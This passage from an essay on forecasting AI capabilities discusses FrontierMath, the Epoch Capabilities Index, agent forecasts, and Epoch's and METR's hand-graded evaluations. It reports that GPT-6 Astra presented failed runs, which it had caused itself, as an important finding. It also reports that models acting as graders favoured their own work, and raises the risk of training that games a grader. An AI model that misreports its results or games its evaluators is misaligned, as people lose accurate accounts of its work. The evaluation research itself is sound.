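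The forecasts that people made after that are harder to defend. On the same scale, a rise from 10% to 32% takes 1.4 units, less than the gap between GPT-4o and the o1 preview. The rise from 10% to 94% took 4.9. A forecaster starting from Epoch's April 2025 result could have expected 32% only by assuming that progress would slow considerably. There was some reason to expect a slowdown, since the hardest problems in a test may need abilities that the others don't, and OpenAI's 25% had not held up in Epoch's test. But AIME scores had shown no sign of one.

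By September 2026, FrontierMath was nearly saturated. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the test, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's results on prime numbers gave a better idea of how far the model's ability extended beyond the test. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered the figure to 240. GPT-6 Astra helped to lower it to 186. In a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, it also improved a term that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

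On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

No benchmark could have predicted when this would happen, because nobody can place an unsolved problem on a scale of difficulty. FrontierMath also tests something narrower, since its problems have known answers and a model works on them alone. In this case, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, although by Alpöge's account Claude was far ahead near the end. The saturation of FrontierMath two months earlier was a sign that open problems were becoming solvable, but it didn't indicate which ones would be solved.

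### Putting easy and hard tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* makes the comparison between AIME and FrontierMath systematic by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Researchers can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two.

Suppose three models take two tests, and the easy test's difficulty is set at zero.

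| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 50% | 4 |

Under the Rasch model, B's 88% on the easy test means that its ability is two units above that test's difficulty, and its 12% on the hard test means that its ability is two units below that test's difficulty. If the easy test has a difficulty of 0, the hard test has a difficulty of 4, and C, which gets half of the hard test right, has an ability of 4. The model predicts that C would score 98% on the easy test.

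This estimate depends on B's score on the hard test. If B had got none of 50 hard questions right, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%. The hard test would then probably be at least 2.8 units above B, with no upper limit. An index can track progress on easier tests, but it can't place a harder test on its scale until some model begins to solve it.

Epoch AI has built a similar index for mathematics alone, using the hardest MATH problems, mock AIME exams, FrontierMath and other competitions. The index adds a slope for each question to the Rasch formula, because some questions separate weaker models from stronger ones more sharply than others. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

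Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to this index and tested them on later models. Two straight lines did best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. This suggests that a forecaster using an index in 2024 would have solved the problem of the floor but still predicted much too slow an improvement, because the pace changed.

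Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the more basic objection that there is no scale of AI capability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. *General capability* accepts that benchmarks can usually rank models correctly, but denies that they can show how much better one model is than another or whether progress is speeding up. The Rasch model has the same problem, because treating equal steps as equal changes in the odds of success is a choice about how to measure. For a task like proving a famous conjecture, going from never succeeding to succeeding once matters far more than any later improvement in the success rate.

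The objection is weaker when a forecaster wants to predict a score. The index then only has to predict how models will do on a particular test, and people can check whether it does.

### Forecasting agents from a general measure

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made such a forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted the best score of any agent at a given date. They used release dates because developers no longer published training compute for most leading models.

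The forecast first uses a straight line to relate a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. It then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the rating into a benchmark score. The line uses only the best models at each date, while the curve uses all the models, which gives it more data.

The researchers tested six versions of the method on 38 older models, each time fitting it to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. Predicting scores directly from the date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Using Elo as an intermediate step reduced the error to 9.5 points, and using a general measure extracted from other benchmark scores reduced it to 8.2. The researchers still chose Elo because almost every leading model had an Elo rating.

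They made separate forecasts for agents with simple software and for the best agents on public leaderboards. The table shows what they expected by January 2026.

| Benchmark | Simple agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

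On SWE-bench Verified, one forecast was too high and the other too low. The best result that a developer had reported by January 2026 was 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the forecast. With a very simple agent, the same model scored 74.4%, 20 points above the other forecast. The researchers had expected elaborate software to add 33 points, but by January 2026 it added only six or seven. They had expected about the same gain as in early 2025, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with their simple agent and 62% with the best one.

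A likely reason is that developers had begun training models to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the software around them. The researchers had warned that almost all their data predated reasoning models, and some of them thought the forecasts were too conservative, which proved right for simple agents. For the best agents, an error of six points over 11 months is a good result, and it is smaller than the method's typical error on older models.

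The method gave much less precise forecasts of when agents would reach a high standard. Apollo Research (2025), where some of the researchers worked, forecast in its summary that agents would match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is little help in deciding when safeguards must be ready.

### Office work graded by hand

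All these benchmarks mark answers automatically. Epoch AI ran a test closer to real employment, giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The models had to find the relevant context and use the same kinds of tools as employees. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model.

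Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round used six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not put the two models 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, so it had produced most of a research report but reached a wrong conclusion.

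Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had nearly equal scores at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

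No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If evaluators keep dropping the tasks that models master, the remaining ones will always look out of reach. Average scores are a better guide to progress, and Fable's rose by 17 points in one release.

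As with exact match in arithmetic, an all-or-nothing standard can hide steady improvement. If a task had ten independent requirements, a model that meets 65% of requirements would satisfy all ten about 1% of the time. That success rate would rise to 14% for a model that meets 82% of requirements, and to 90% for one that meets 99%. Real requirements are not independent, and the last few may be the hardest, so the success rate could rise much more slowly than this.

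### Why an index can hide a 17-point gap

Because the test has only 11 tasks, chance could explain part of the 17-point gap between the two models. If two equally good models typically differ by 20 points on a single task, in either direction, their averages over 11 tasks will typically differ by about six points. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to produce a 17-point gap, but the true gap could easily be 10 or 25 points.

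The rest probably arises because the index averages over different subjects. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. Two models can thus have similar totals but different strengths, and a forecaster who knows only the totals cannot tell which model suits a given job.

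Whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra ranks higher depends on which professional tasks are in the test, much as it does with academic benchmarks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance, biology and chip design. Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's test, but GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although it did badly at software engineering.

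Scores on the index also change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra's score as 169, three points above Lee's figure, and report a record of 174 for Fable 5.2. Epoch now publishes the probability that one model is more capable than another, and gives GPT-6 Astra only a 72% chance of being ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. Small differences on the index should therefore carry little weight in a forecast, even one about benchmarks.

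### Tasks that require judgement

METR has found a similar gap in work on AI itself. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that no program can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

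Models are improving at this work too. METR rated the best models of a year earlier clearly below its bar for designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 borderline above it. That bar must be lower than being useful to METR's staff. One change of rating on one kind of task is too little to fit a trend to, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but limited that judgement to tasks whose results can be verified.

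An earlier METR experiment, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), shows how much a model's measured success can depend on the grading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from open-source software projects, and its code passed automatic tests on 38% of them. When people reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would, they found none ready to use as it stood. Much of it worked but lacked proper tests or documentation, or was poorly written.

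Both assessments covered the same model and tasks, so differences in difficulty or training can't explain the drop. With only 18 tasks, the true share of usable results could be as high as 15%. The model is also old. But a forecast of how much finished work it would deliver, based on its automatic score, would have been far too optimistic.

### Does training explain the gap?

The usual explanation is that developers train models on tasks whose answers are easy to check, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A program can check a numerical answer, a Lean proof or a piece of code. Whether a research plan is worth pursuing is much harder to check automatically, and may not become clear for months.

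OpenAI's own results for two successive models broadly fit this.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| BenchCAD | 83.3% | 95.9% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's data science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The same model solved nearly all of a test of research-level mathematics but only half of a set of design tasks, barely more than its predecessor. AutomationBench scores, however, more than doubled after what OpenAI describes as targeted training for professional environments. The methods that worked in mathematics can evidently work for professional tasks too.

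One of Epoch's measures suggests that ease of checking only partly explains where progress sped up. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems that a computer scores automatically, yet progress on it did not speed up when reasoning models arrived. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. If so, progress depends mostly on which tasks developers choose to train on, and ease of checking matters because it makes some tasks easier to train on. The evidence is weak because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

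Three other explanations don't depend on differences in training. First, benchmarks often give full credit for a correct final answer, while an employer also wants the result to be clear, complete and in the house style. METR's experiment shows how large the gap between these two standards can be. Second, models may lack information that employees pick up at work. This seems less important in Epoch's test, at least for design, because Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart. Third, Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers usually aim for questions that separate the latest models from earlier ones, not questions that represent a job.

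These explanations lead to different forecasts. If the problem is mostly missing information or incomplete work, better tools and clearer instructions should close much of the gap quickly. If the problem is mostly training, progress will depend on whether developers find a reliable way to grade open-ended work. They could use models as graders, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and METR found them worse than people at grading arguments. A model trained on such a grader's scores might learn to produce more of what the grader already rates highly.

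Fable's score rose from 65% to 82%, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, no higher than its predecessor, so a newer model does not always do better at this work. Two rounds of one small test are too little evidence to tell which pattern will last. For now, forecasters have much better grounds for extending a trend in mathematics than for assuming that office work will improve at the same pace.
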